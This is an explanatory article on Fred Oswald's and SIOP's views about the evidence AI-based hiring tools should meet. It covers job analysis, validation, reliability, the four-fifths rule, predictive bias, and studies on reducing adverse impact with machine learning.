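# Fred Oswald on validity, fairness and adverse impact in algorithmic hiring tools

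## Who is Fred Oswald, and what did a hiring test have to show before AI?

Fred Oswald is an industrial-organizational psychologist who studies people at work, especially the tests employers use to choose them. He and various co-authors argue that a hiring tool built on artificial intelligence is still a hiring test, and that the companies that sell and use it should provide the same evidence that psychologists and courts have long demanded for older tests. That evidence covers how scores relate to the job, how consistent the scores are, and how the tool affects different groups' chances of being hired.

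Oswald earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1999 and was a professor at Rice University in Houston for years. He is now at the University of California, Irvine's School of Education, according to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's professional body in the United States. He was SIOP's president in 2017–18, before it issued its 2023 recommendations on AI-based hiring assessments. From 2022 to 2025 he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the U.S. President. The committee's first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, came from universities, a union federation, non-profits and companies such as Google and Workday.

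In 2026 Oswald became editor in chief of *Psychological Methods*, a journal on how psychologists collect and analyze data. He also represents the American Psychological Association, according to SIOP, on the committee that manages the revision of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, one of the rulebooks he wants AI companies to follow. AMS (2025), a company that sells recruitment services to other firms, lists him as a member of its Ethical AI in Talent Board. AMS launched the board in November 2024, and the board produced a charter on the use of AI in hiring in April 2025.

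### How psychologists build and check a test

Suppose an insurer needs people to answer customers' calls about claims. A psychologist designing a hiring test for this job starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of the job's tasks and what a worker needs to do them. She might sit beside agents for a few days, interview their supervisors and ask both groups to rate each task's importance. She then lists the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) the job requires. For claims agents, the list might include reading comprehension and patience with angry callers. Agents also need to know the insurer's own policies, but the test doesn't need to cover them if the company teaches them in the first week.

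Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) point out in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* that no single method of job analysis is compulsory. The analysis guides the choice of predictors, which are the questions, exercises or interviews that the insurer will score, and of the criterion, which is the outcome those scores are meant to predict. Common criteria include supervisors' ratings, sales and turnover. A bad criterion can ruin a good test. For example, an insurer that counts only calls per hour will end up choosing agents who hang up early.

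The psychologist then validates the test by gathering evidence for it. In a criterion-related study, she compares test scores with the criterion. She can test applicants and collect ratings a year later for those the insurer hired, or she can avoid the wait by testing agents who already work there. Either way, the result is usually a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that scores and performance have no straight-line relationship, while 1 means that performance rises with the score along an exact straight line.

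Real tests have correlations well below 1, which are easy to misread. With a correlation of 0.3, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.3 standard deviations above average on the job. Squaring the correlation shows that only 9 percent of the variation in performance goes with variation in scores. Yet if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50 if the insurer had picked applicants at random. That improvement is worth having over a thousand hires, though the test is a weak basis for judging any one applicant.

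Reliability limits how high the correlation can go. A reliable test gives the same person much the same score on another day, from another rater or on another version. The criterion needs reliability too, because nobody can predict ratings well if two supervisors disagree about who the good agents are. A standard formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

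With a true correlation of 0.5, a test reliability of 0.8 and a rating reliability of 0.6, the psychologist will observe a correlation of only about 0.35. She also sees job performance only for the people hired, which usually makes the correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants.

Some tests need no such study, because the test is a piece of the job. An employer can defend a typing test for typists by showing that the job involves typing and that the test samples that work fairly. Psychologists call this content validation. The insurer could defend a simulated claims call the same way, but not a personality questionnaire, because the federal guidelines on hiring tests rule out content validation as the main support for a test of traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership. The same rule applies to an AI-based assessment that infers personality from a recorded voice,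 so an employer would need other evidence as the main support for using it.

Two professional documents set out how to do all this. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) covers hiring and promotion. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three US associations in education, psychology and measurement, covers tests of every kind, including school exams. Neither has the force of law. Both define validity as the extent to which "accumulated evidence and theory" support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore depends on how the scores are interpreted and used, so the evidence may support using the insurer's test to choose claims agents but not managers.

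The definition mentions theory, and psychologists were arguing long before AI about whether a hiring test needs one. Tippins and colleagues describe some who complained that interviews, biographical questionnaires and other popular predictors had little theory behind them. Others answered that scores are useful if they correlate with an outcome the organization cares about, and that knowing why is helpful but not necessary. The three authors leave the question open but clearly favor theory, arguing that an employer who understands why a test works can improve it, apply it to other jobs, and notice when a change in the work has made it obsolete.

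Psychologists also check a test for bias, which they define more narrowly than most people do. Measurement bias means that something irrelevant raises or lowers a particular group's scores, as when dense wording in an arithmetic test lowers the scores of people who are still learning English. Predictive bias means that the test's predictions are systematically too high or too low for a group. If the insurer's test predicts a rating of 3.5 for everybody who scores 70, but women with that score average 3.8, the test underpredicts women's performance. Adverse impact, by contrast, is a substantially lower selection rate for one legally protected group than for another. A test can be free of predictive bias and still have adverse impact if the groups differ on average in what it measures.

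### What the law asks

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A rejected applicant can challenge a test by arguing that the employer meant to discriminate, or by bringing a disparate impact claim, which is based on the test's effects and requires no proof of intent. Disparate impact arguments are therefore much more common in Title VII cases about tests, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Congress added disparate impact claims to the statute in 1991.

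A disparate impact case has up to three stages, which Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* describes with attention to the numbers each side needs. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice, such as the insurer's test, has a disparate impact on a protected group. If she succeeds, the insurer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer without a job analysis and a validation study has little to offer the court at this stage. Even with a good study, the insurer can lose if the plaintiff shows that another practice would have served its purpose with less impact and that the insurer refused to adopt it.

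In 1978 four federal agencies published the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to tell employers what evidence the government would expect. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII and is now moving to rescind the document, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Tippins and colleagues concede that the Guidelines are out of date in places but add that they are built into forty years of case law.

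The Guidelines cover any selection procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, such as hiring, promotion, demotion, retention or referral. The agencies' official questions and answers of 1979 list educational and physical requirements, application forms, interviews and probationary periods among these procedures. Under this definition, a program that ranks résumés is a test, even if nobody designed it as one. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which has overseen hiring by companies with federal contracts, took this view in 2019, saying that a contractor would have to validate an AI-based procedure that had adverse impact.

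An employer whose test has adverse impact must either validate the test or change its procedure to remove the impact. If the test has no adverse impact, the agencies don't require a validation study, even if the test has nothing to do with the job. The law is looser here than the professional standards. Tippins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a random-number generator, which can quickly cut down a huge pool of applicants without adverse impact. No employer would want to use it, because it does nothing to find people who can do the work.

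### How big a gap counts

So a great deal depends on what counts as a substantially lower rate. The best-known answer is the four-fifths rule, in section 4D of the Guidelines as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Under the same section, a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

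For example, a small employer might hire 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, which are rates of 30 and 20 percent. The impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. This is well under 0.8, so the employer fails the rule. But group B is small, and four more hires from it would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8.

A significance test asks how often a gap of this size would turn up by luck if the employer really treated both groups alike. The usual version divides the gap between the rates by its standard error:

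z = (rate A − rate B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall hiring rate, 80 out of 300 or about 0.267, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The standard error is 0.054, so z is 0.10 divided by 0.054, or about 1.85. By convention, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if z exceeds 1.96. This gap is not significant, since luck alone would produce one at least as large about 6 or 7 times in 100.

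Now take a large employer with 30,000 applicants and a gap of only two percentage points.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) |
| Hired from group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2,800 of 10,000 (28%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| z | about 1.85 | about 3.6 |
| Extra hires for group B to match group A's rate | 10 | 200 |
| Variance in hiring explained by group | 1.1% | 0.04% |

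The large employer easily passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test, because luck would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 10,000. For given hiring rates, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so the small employer would have reached a z of 5.8 with ten times as many applicants and the same percentages. Statistical significance measures how sure one can be that a gap is more than luck. It doesn't measure practical significance, which is whether the gap is big enough to matter.

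Oswald wrote about this distinction before he wrote about AI hiring tools. His 2017 chapter with Eric Dunleavy and Amy Shaw, "Measuring Practical Significance in Adverse Impact Analysis", is in a Routledge handbook for people who run such analyses for employers and courts. Ruland reported in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance* that OFCCP later cited the chapter in its guidance. The office defined practical significance in terms of "meaningful harm to the disfavored group" and acknowledged that a barely noticeable gap can be statistically significant in a large data set.

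There is less agreement on how to measure that harm. Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, recommend common research statistics such as the percentage of variance explained, which is the last row of the table. On that measure, the large employer's gap is almost zero. The small employer's gap also looks tiny, at 1.1 percent, although group B's applicants there were only two-thirds as likely to be hired as group A's. Counting lost jobs instead makes the large employer's gap the bigger one, with 200 jobs lost compared with 10 at the small employer. The choice of measure can decide a case, and the federal appeals courts have not settled it. Tobia describes a split between them over whether a small impact, such as one percent, is legally insignificant. Many analysts still use the four-fifths rule and the significance test despite the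 known drawbacks of both, according to *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025).

This arithmetic requires only a count of who applied and who passed, not knowledge of how the test works. Dunleavy therefore told Ruland that analysts can check AI-enhanced tools for adverse impact "just like traditional selection tools". The difference is scale. Tippins and colleagues mention an employer that was considering an automated résumé screener because it received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. If those came from two groups of equal size and the screener passed about 30 percent, a gap of roughly a quarter of a percentage point between the groups' pass rates would be statistically significant.

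## What evidence do Oswald and SIOP ask of an AI hiring tool?

An analyst can check a tool for adverse impact without knowing how it works, but needs to know much more to find out whether it picks good workers. In 2021 Oswald, Nancy Tippins and Morton McPhail listed the open questions about AI-based tools and asked SIOP to write guidance on them, which it did in 2022 and 2023.

Tippins and colleagues describe each tool by its technology, its data and its algorithm. The technology is the format, such as an online game or a video interview. A single format can measure many qualities, so it makes no sense to call video interviews valid in general. The algorithm is the calculation that turns an applicant's data into a score. A supervised algorithm learns from past cases to predict a criterion such as supervisors' ratings. An unsupervised algorithm has no criterion and sorts people into clusters,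 which an employer might use to find applicants who resemble its best staff. The three authors expect the choice of algorithm to matter less than the quality of the data, since different algorithms often make very similar predictions.

The data range from intentional, such as answers to test questions, to incidental, which applicants produce with little effort or control and sometimes without knowing it. A game can record every mouse click and the time between clicks. A video interview can provide data on voice quality, word length and the number of personal pronouns. An employer can also collect social media posts that an applicant wrote for friends years ago.

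The authors raise eleven concerns, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Concerns | One of the open questions |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool measures | Theory behind the predictors, job analysis, job relevancy | Does a correlation with the criterion establish job-relatedness by itself? |
| How well it works | Methodology, validity, reliability, changes to the system | What level of prediction is acceptable from a machine learning model? |
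| How it treats applicants | Control over data, applicants' reactions, communications, ethics | Is it fair to use data outside an applicant's control? |

Nearly every concern ends in a list of such questions, and the authors deliberately withhold their own detailed answers. Some of the questions are decades old, such as when an employer should revalidate a test. The authors mainly ask SIOP to explain how its Principles apply to AI. They do not want SIOP to rewrite the Principles, which they think reflect the established science.

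### Is a strong correlation enough?

Much of the 2021 paper deals with the old dispute over whether an employer needs to know why a predictor works. An algorithm might find that applicants who took theology courses do better in sales, even though the job has nothing to do with religion and nobody at the company can explain the link. Psychologists who see an explanation as merely "nice to know" would use the predictor anyway. Tippins and colleagues concede that Title VII would not require a justification if the predictor had no adverse impact.

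To defend the theology finding, a data scientist might set aside a random 20 percent of the sales staff, build the model on the rest, and check its predictions on the people set aside. This guards well against luck, but not against a pattern peculiar to one company at one time. Perhaps a gifted sales manager used to recruit from a nearby seminary and trained his recruits well. They would appear in both parts of the data, so the finding would pass the test but no longer hold after he left.

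In the paper's other example, a company finds that past leadership experience predicts performance as a manager, and then that men get higher performance ratings than women. This could happen because men get, and accept, more chances to lead. Leadership experience would then partly stand in for gender, and women would lose points for opportunities they never had. A bigger sample would only confirm the correlation. A job analysis is more useful because it lets the employer look for direct measures of the skills managers need.

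SIOP (2022) took a firmer position in a statement that January, listing five minimal requirements for AI-based assessments. Scores should be fair and unbiased, accurately predict performance or another relevant outcome, and stay consistent when a person retakes the assessment. The content and scoring should be clearly related to the job, and developers should document every step so that others can audit it. Because prediction and job-relatedness are separate requirements, a model that relied on theology courses could predict performance accurately and still fail to qualify.

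Psychologists are less united. Wu, Courey and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Open Seas of AI-Based Hiring Technologies*, describe a session at SIOP's 2023 conference in which they and Oswald asked 30 to 40 attendees, in small groups, about such questions. The groups generally felt that theory should support a hiring test but isn't always necessary, and they didn't want it to hold back new methods. They valued job analysis largely as a legal defense. Each group covered only two of the seven topics, with 15 minutes for each, so the session suggests the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

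### A scored video interview for a sales job

In January 2023 SIOP published longer recommendations by an eleven-member task force that included Oswald. Some members worked for testing firms, which gave them practical knowledge and a commercial interest in the result. SIOP says a key theme is that AI-based assessments should meet the same standards as traditional tests, though the way to show this may differ. The document covers prediction, consistency, fairness, operational use and documentation. SIOP cannot force vendors to follow the recommendations.

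In an invented example, a software company wants to screen applicants for sales jobs, and a vendor offers it a scored video interview. Applicants record answers to five questions at home. The vendor's program transcribes the answers, extracts hundreds of features from the words and voices, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100.

The company should start with a job analysis, even if its managers think they already know what salespeople do, because sales jobs vary widely. One representative may call strangers all day while another looks after the same ten customers for years. Many vendors offer a ready-made list of competencies instead of a job analysis, but Tippins and colleagues warn that such lists often leave out whatever the vendor's test doesn't measure.

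The next evidence concerns the criterion, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. Data scientists call this outcome the "ground truth", but most records of job performance are less accurate than that name implies. Even sales totals can mislead, because a mediocre representative with rich customers can outsell a good one with poor customers. The vendor could avoid this problem by training the program to match past interviewers' scores, but then it would be imitating the interviewers. Suppose its scores correlate 0.6 with theirs, and theirs correlate 0.3 with later sales. If the program picks up only what the interviewers noticed, its correlation with sales will be about 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

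Past hiring decisions can be an even worse guide. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, a research review from Purdue University, Campion (2025) gives the example of recruiters who skim 100 applications to find a few people to interview. A model trained on all 100 decisions learns mostly from applications that nobody read closely.

The recommendations also address whether the training sample represents the people the tool will score. If the vendor trains the program only on the company's experienced representatives, the program may give newcomers low scores for not knowing the jargon. Campion puts the minimum sample size at many hundreds of people and says accurate measurement takes many thousands.

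Small samples are especially risky when a program extracts hundreds of features. If a company has data on 200 sales representatives and 100 features that have nothing to do with sales, an ordinary regression will, on average, seem to explain about half the variation in sales (100/199), a correlation of about 0.7. With 199 features the fit would be perfect. Machine learning methods can limit this problem, but the company should still ask for the correlation among people whose data the vendor did not use to build the model, and be suspicious if it is very high. Tippins and colleagues say that psychologists would be highly skeptical of a correlation of 0.75 between a structured interview and overall job performance.

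Now suppose the vendor brings a model it has already trained at a phone company. Campion expects a generic product to predict less well than one built for the employer, and says employers should evaluate its accuracy rather than assume it. The software company can compare the two jobs, then have its own representatives take the interview and check whether their scores correlate with their sales. A small firm may not learn much from this. With 50 representatives, a correlation of 0.2 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, so the company could not rule out that the tool is useless there.

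A program can seem more reliable than it is because it gives the same recording the same score every time. The company needs to know whether an applicant would get a similar score if she recorded new answers a week later, perhaps in a noisier room. Talkative applicants may also score well just because they use more of the words the program looks for. The conference attendees agreed that someone should check the reliability of AI-based assessments, but Wu and colleagues report no consensus on how. Suggestions included retesting people and borrowing methods from computer-adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far.

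Many vendors want to update their algorithms often, some after every applicant. This can help if the job or the applicants have really changed, but an update may also fit the model to quirks in the latest data. An applicant might score 71 in March and pass, while someone who gives the same answers in April scores 66 and fails. Tippins and colleagues point out that each update calls for a new technical report and a policy on old scores. Updates also make adverse impact harder to analyze, because applicants who applied at different times have in effect taken different tests. Campion is much more positive about machine learning but also leaves open how to validate a model that keeps changing. The company could ask the vendor to freeze the model for each round of hiring and validate any new version before using it.

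The documentation should cover all of this. The 2021 paper lists many things a vendor should be able to explain, starting with where the data came from and how the vendor cleaned and combined them. The list also covers how the vendor handled missing answers, how it kept a large vocabulary from counting as sales skill, and whether an outsider could reproduce the analysis.

Tippins and colleagues also want to know how many algorithms the vendor tried and whether it chose among them only after seeing the results, a practice they call suspect. If a vendor tries 20 unrelated and worthless models on the same 100 people, the best will show a correlation of about 0.19 by luck alone. An employer has good reason to press for answers, because the federal guidelines do not let it rely on a vendor's assurances that the product is valid.

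### Data that applicants don't know they are giving

The conference attendees agreed most strongly about "stealth" data, which employers collect without applicants' knowledge. They mentioned social media most often, but the term could also cover mouse clicks in a game. In the sales interview, applicants know that the company will hear their answers but may not know that a program is also analyzing their voices.

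Tippins and colleagues describe several policies an employer could adopt. It could use whatever data it finds, on the grounds that applicants have never controlled what a former boss says about them. It could refuse all data outside applicants' control, which might also rule out some traditional background questions. Or it could ask for consent, as an Illinois law has required since 2020 for video interviews that employers analyze with AI. The psychologists' code of ethics treats applying for a job as implied consent to routine testing, but Tippins and colleagues doubt that this clearly extends to data an applicant doesn't know about.

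Employers may lose little by giving up some of these data. The 2021 paper mentions a vendor that dropped facial analysis from its interviews because it added too little to prediction. Campion reports that facial features and tone of voice have generally added little, and that few reputable vendors now score them.

### What the research shows so far

Campion's review makes the main case against the doubts of 2021. He concludes that machine learning can meet the basic principles of personnel selection, including job-relatedness and reliability. He draws on nearly 20 studies in leading journals, the earliest from 2016. In some, models used work histories to predict turnover among schoolteachers, or interviews to predict supervisors' ratings of call center and maintenance workers. The correlations were about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical correction, similar to those for tests of mental ability.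 If scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56 of every 100 people in the top half on the tool would also be in the top half on the job. At 0.40, about 63 would be.

In an early study Oswald co-wrote, computer scores for applicants' essays agreed with trained raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with each other, with a correlation of about 0.60. Where researchers checked other kinds of reliability, such as consistency on retesting, the results were usually similar to those for ordinary tests and interviews.

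These results are an advance on 2021, when Tippins and colleagues found too little research on machine learning in hiring for informed comparisons. But they are better evidence of what a careful team can build than of how well the tools on sale to employers work. Campion says researchers have not yet shown that personality scores from machine learning predict job performance. He also finds almost no independent research in his field on how well the widely sold programs for matching candidates to jobs work. His conclusion is therefore compatible with the complaint that many vendors don't publish their evidence.

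Campion disagrees more directly with the 2021 paper about whether anyone can understand these models. The paper describes many of them as black boxes, but Campion replies that a manager can spend a few hours examining what a model scores and how much weight each feature gets. In one study, a model scored a customer service exercise partly on words such as "apologize", "resolve" and "delivery", which are clearly relevant to the job. Another measured leadership partly through words such as "board" and "military". Since far more men than women have served in the military, a list like this could recreate the leadership problem from the 2021 paper, though an employer who can see the list can look into it. Even so, a manager who sees "theology" near the top of a list might not know why it predicts sales.

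Campion is much more cautious about large language models such as ChatGPT. A recruiter can paste in an interview answer and ask for a score, but in mid-2025 he thought the score would probably not be accurate enough to replace human judgment. He also thought such models were unlikely to match purpose-built ones, although studies were still under way. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so his estimate of their accuracy may be out of date. An employer would still need to validate the whole scoring procedure, including its prompt, and check it again whenever the provider replaces the model.

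Applicants use language models too. In Campion's experience, those who submit AI-written answers for highly skilled jobs tend to be weaker candidates, and their answers are too generic to score well. For less skilled jobs, he warns, such answers may be good enough to hide serious weaknesses. He advises employers to use unsupervised remote assessments only with safeguards against cheating. The invented sales interview is open to such cheating because applicants record it at home. A validation study of employees who answered in their own words is weak evidence of how well the interview works for applicants who read AI-written answers from a screen.

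### The next edition of the Standards

SIOP could add guidance on AI without revising its Principles, but the broader *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are getting a full revision. The American Educational Research Association, one of the three associations that publish the Standards, announced a 16-member revision committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). Oswald sits on the three-person management committee that will see the new edition through to publication.

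Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that some members of the National Council on Measurement in Education, another of the publishers, asked for the new edition to include standards on AI, machine learning and automation. The revision was still under way in 2026, when AERA scheduled a session for members to comment on major changes proposed for the operations chapters, which cover test development, scoring, documentation and the rights of test takers.

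## Can an AI tool predict performance well and also reduce adverse impact, as vendors claim?

Companies that sell AI-based assessments say that their tools remove human bias by treating every applicant alike, and widen the pool by evaluating people recruiters would not have time to consider. Many also say that their tools have less adverse impact than traditional tests, predict performance better, or both. In 2021 Tippins and colleagues accepted that AI might reduce bias and widen the pool, but called the evidence for this "scarce to nonexistent". Vendors often did not share their data on adverse impact and prediction, so nobody could compare their tools with older ones.

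The three authors relied partly on a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, who examined the claims of 18 vendors and found that most were not very open about their practices. Outsiders now have a little more information. University of Virginia's *New Public Database Brings Transparency to AI Tools Used in Hiring* announces the TARAI Index, a public database of AI tools used across the hiring process. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) offers a method, with public data and code, that outside researchers can use to check whether products that infer applicants' personalities give stable results. But researchers need performance records, which employers hold, to find out whether high scorers do better at work.

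Oswald made a similar complaint about games in Rice University's *AI technology no silver bullet for hiring the best employees*. Employers hope applicants will enjoy playing them and that the results will be at least as useful as those from a test. "No doubt games are engaging, but we need much more data," he said. He also warned that an algorithm may have too little data on minority groups and people with disabilities to identify their talents.

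AI tools may not widen the applicant pool either. Tippins and colleagues cite a writer's description of a "closed loop", in which advertisements attract certain kinds of applicants, a program scores them, and the employer uses the results to target its next advertisements. An ordinary adverse impact analysis would miss people who never saw the advertisement, because it includes only those who applied.

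### Three things that people call bias

A vendor that calls its tool fair could mean several things. SIOP's Principles describe four meanings of fairness:

- Equal outcomes, so that every group passes at the same rate.
- Equal treatment, including the same testing conditions and the same chances to practice or retake the test.
- Comparable access to what the test measures, so that poor eyesight, for example, doesn't lower a score in arithmetic.
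- Lack of bias in the scores and their predictions.

The Principles do not require equal outcomes, although a gap in pass rates is a good reason to look for bias. This is why SIOP's advice on AI treats fairness, bias and adverse impact as separate concepts. Many computer scientists use the words differently, and may call an algorithm biased because groups' pass rates differ or because it is more accurate for one group. A psychologist and a data scientist can therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a tool is fair. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that designers of "fairness-aware" algorithms have concentrated on adverse impact and paid little attention to predictive bias.

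Psychologists usually test for predictive bias with a regression:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Y is the criterion, such as a performance rating, X is the test score, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, people with the same score get the same average rating in both groups. A nonzero b₂ means one group's ratings are higher at a given score, and a nonzero b₃ means the gap between the groups changes with the score.

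On the insurer's test, women who score 70 get ratings 0.3 points higher than predicted. If the prediction is right for men, G is 1 for women and the gap is the same at every score, then b₂ is 0.3 and b₃ is zero. Zhang and colleagues say researchers find differences in b₂ more often than in b₃, and that a common regression line typically overpredicts the performance of racial minorities.

The test has a serious weakness because it treats the supervisors' ratings as accurate. If men and women performed equally well but supervisors rated women 0.3 points too low, a tool that measured performance accurately would fail the test, since women would get lower ratings than men with the same score. But a tool that had learned from the ratings to mark women down by the same amount would pass. An employer can't tell from the regression which situation it is in, so it also has to examine how supervisors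 arrive at their ratings.

### Why an unbiased test can still have adverse impact

Now suppose the ratings are accurate and the test has no predictive bias, but one group scores half a standard deviation lower on average. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff that passes 30 percent of the higher-scoring group passes about 15 percent of the other. The impact ratio is 0.51, far below the four-fifths threshold. Even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations gives a ratio of 0.78, which is still below the threshold.

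| Share of higher-scoring group that passes | Impact ratio, difference of 0.2 | Impact ratio, difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The same test can show little adverse impact when an employer uses it to screen out the bottom fifth of applicants and severe adverse impact when the employer uses it to select the top tenth. A vendor's impact ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate.

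It also means little without evidence of validity, as the random-number generator example shows. A vendor could even reduce adverse impact by adding random noise to its tool's scores. Suppose the test with the half-point gap has a correlation of 0.40 with performance within each group, and the vendor adds noise that varies as much as the scores. At the 30 percent cutoff, the impact ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.63, so the vendor could truthfully advertise less adverse impact, even though the correlation with performance falls to 0.28.

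Cognitive ability tests often predict performance well but show large score differences between groups, while personality tests tend to show smaller differences and predict less well. Psychologists call this trade-off the diversity–validity dilemma. Vendors who promise both good prediction and low adverse impact are in effect claiming that their tools avoid it.

### Changing the training data

One way to pursue both goals is to change the examples an algorithm learns from. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, used data on 2,501 applicants for US service jobs. Each applicant had completed a questionnaire about traits such as sociability and work ethic and recorded answers to five interview questions. The company had passed 60 percent of White applicants, 46 percent of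 Black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants to the next stage.

An algorithm that imitates such decisions tends to reproduce the gaps. The researchers therefore added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants to the training data, or generated similar artificial ones, until the groups had equal pass rates. They also tried other ratios, training 9,702 models in all, and tested each model on real applicants whom they had left out of its training. The most accurate model, which used both the interviews and the questionnaires, changed only slightly:

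| Most accurate model, passing half of applicants | Original training data | Equal pass rates in training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the company's decisions | 70.6% | 69.3% |
| Black–White impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic–White impact ratio | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The researchers then overcorrected the training data so that Black and Hispanic applicants in it passed 1.4 times as often as White applicants. For the same type of model, this raised the impact ratio for non-White applicants as a whole by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

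The loss of accuracy may matter less than it seems, because the study measured accuracy as agreement with the company's own screening decisions and had no data on job performance. If the company had been wrongly rejecting good Hispanic applicants, a model that matched its decisions less often might have chosen better workers.

Some of the biggest improvements in adverse impact came from weak models. Overcorrection raised the average adverse impact ratio of the questionnaire-only models from 0.74 to 0.85, but lowered their accuracy from 56.8 to 54.4 percent. A program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the company 50.6 percent of the time. Better data helped more than the adjustment did. Without adjustment, the interview-only models averaged 62.5 percent accuracy and a ratio of 0.84, beating the unadjusted questionnaire-only models on both measures.

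### Building the limit into the algorithm

Another approach is to penalize the algorithm during training whenever its choices would break a limit on adverse impact. The program learns from data that include race but can't use an applicant's race when it scores her. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best trade-off between performance and adverse impact then comes from ranking people by this score:

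score = expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

The algorithm estimates both parts from the applicant's test results and other data. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the bonus and grows as the employer demands a higher impact ratio.

The formula is meant to help Black applicants, but it can rank a strong Black applicant below a White applicant with a lower expected rating. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a Black applicant has an expected rating of 3.9, but her profile is more typical of White applicants, so the algorithm puts her probability of being Black at 10 percent. Her score is 3.95. Another applicant has an expected rating of 3.7 and a 70 percent probability of being Black, so his score is 4.05. He ranks above her even if he is White.

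The scores also become biased predictors, because the bonus raises them without raising anyone's performance. A simulation of 4,320 runs used five common predictors, including cognitive ability and a structured interview, and varied the pass rate, the required impact ratio and the size of the group differences. Predictive bias was statistically significant in 89.6 percent of the runs. On average, a single regression line for all applicants overpredicted the performance of minority applicants.

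In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the correlation with performance from 0.48 to 0.37. At 0.7, the adjusted algorithm rejected more than 20 percent of the minority applicants whom the unadjusted one would have selected. Predictive bias also appeared in real test data from entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

One exception to the proof is when the ordinary algorithm already meets the employer's limit, in which case λ is zero and nothing changes. Some employers might also accept slightly inflated predictions for a group to hire more of its members, and the proof doesn't show that they shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether predictive bias is worse than the adverse impact it replaces. But a vendor that makes such an adjustment can't also claim that its scores mean the same thing for every group unless it has checked.

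A third study in the same article, by Song and colleagues, offers a tool to help employers choose among such trade-offs. Earlier methods could balance only two goals, such as validity and group differences, but this one can add a third, such as cost. It looks for combinations of tests for which no change would improve one goal without hurting another. An employer might learn, for example, that a slightly less predictive combination would save money and narrow the gap between groups. The tool can reveal waste in a badly designed procedure, but the employer still has to decide how much validity to give up.

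### Has anyone escaped the dilemma?

Researchers have become more hopeful. In *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, Campion and Campion (2023) wrote that machine learning "may or may not" be able to reduce group differences and that attempts to do so could create predictive bias. Two years later, Campion reported that almost all the studies he reviewed had examined group differences. None had found that machine learning increased adverse impact, and some had found a slight reduction. This eases the fear that AI will make hiring more discriminatory, but a tool with no more adverse impact than an older procedure may still have plenty.

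Campion also describes a 2024 study he co-authored, in which using machine learning to score applicants' past experience both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact. The scores added information about skills that the employer's other measures had missed. Like the interview results in Hickman and colleagues' data, this suggests that employers gain more from measuring something new than from adjusting the scores they already have. The study is the best evidence that a tool can do both, as vendors claim, though one study can't show how often this will work.

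Evidence from commercial products is harder to judge. One hiring platform measures applicants' "soft skills" and builds a custom model for each job. An analysis of the platform covered 60 jobs at 26 employers and roughly 400,000 candidates. Average impact ratios were 0.93 for Black versus White candidates, 0.97 for Hispanic versus White candidates, and 0.98 for women versus men. The platform can generate hundreds of versions of an assessment and keep one that does well on both accuracy and adverse impact.

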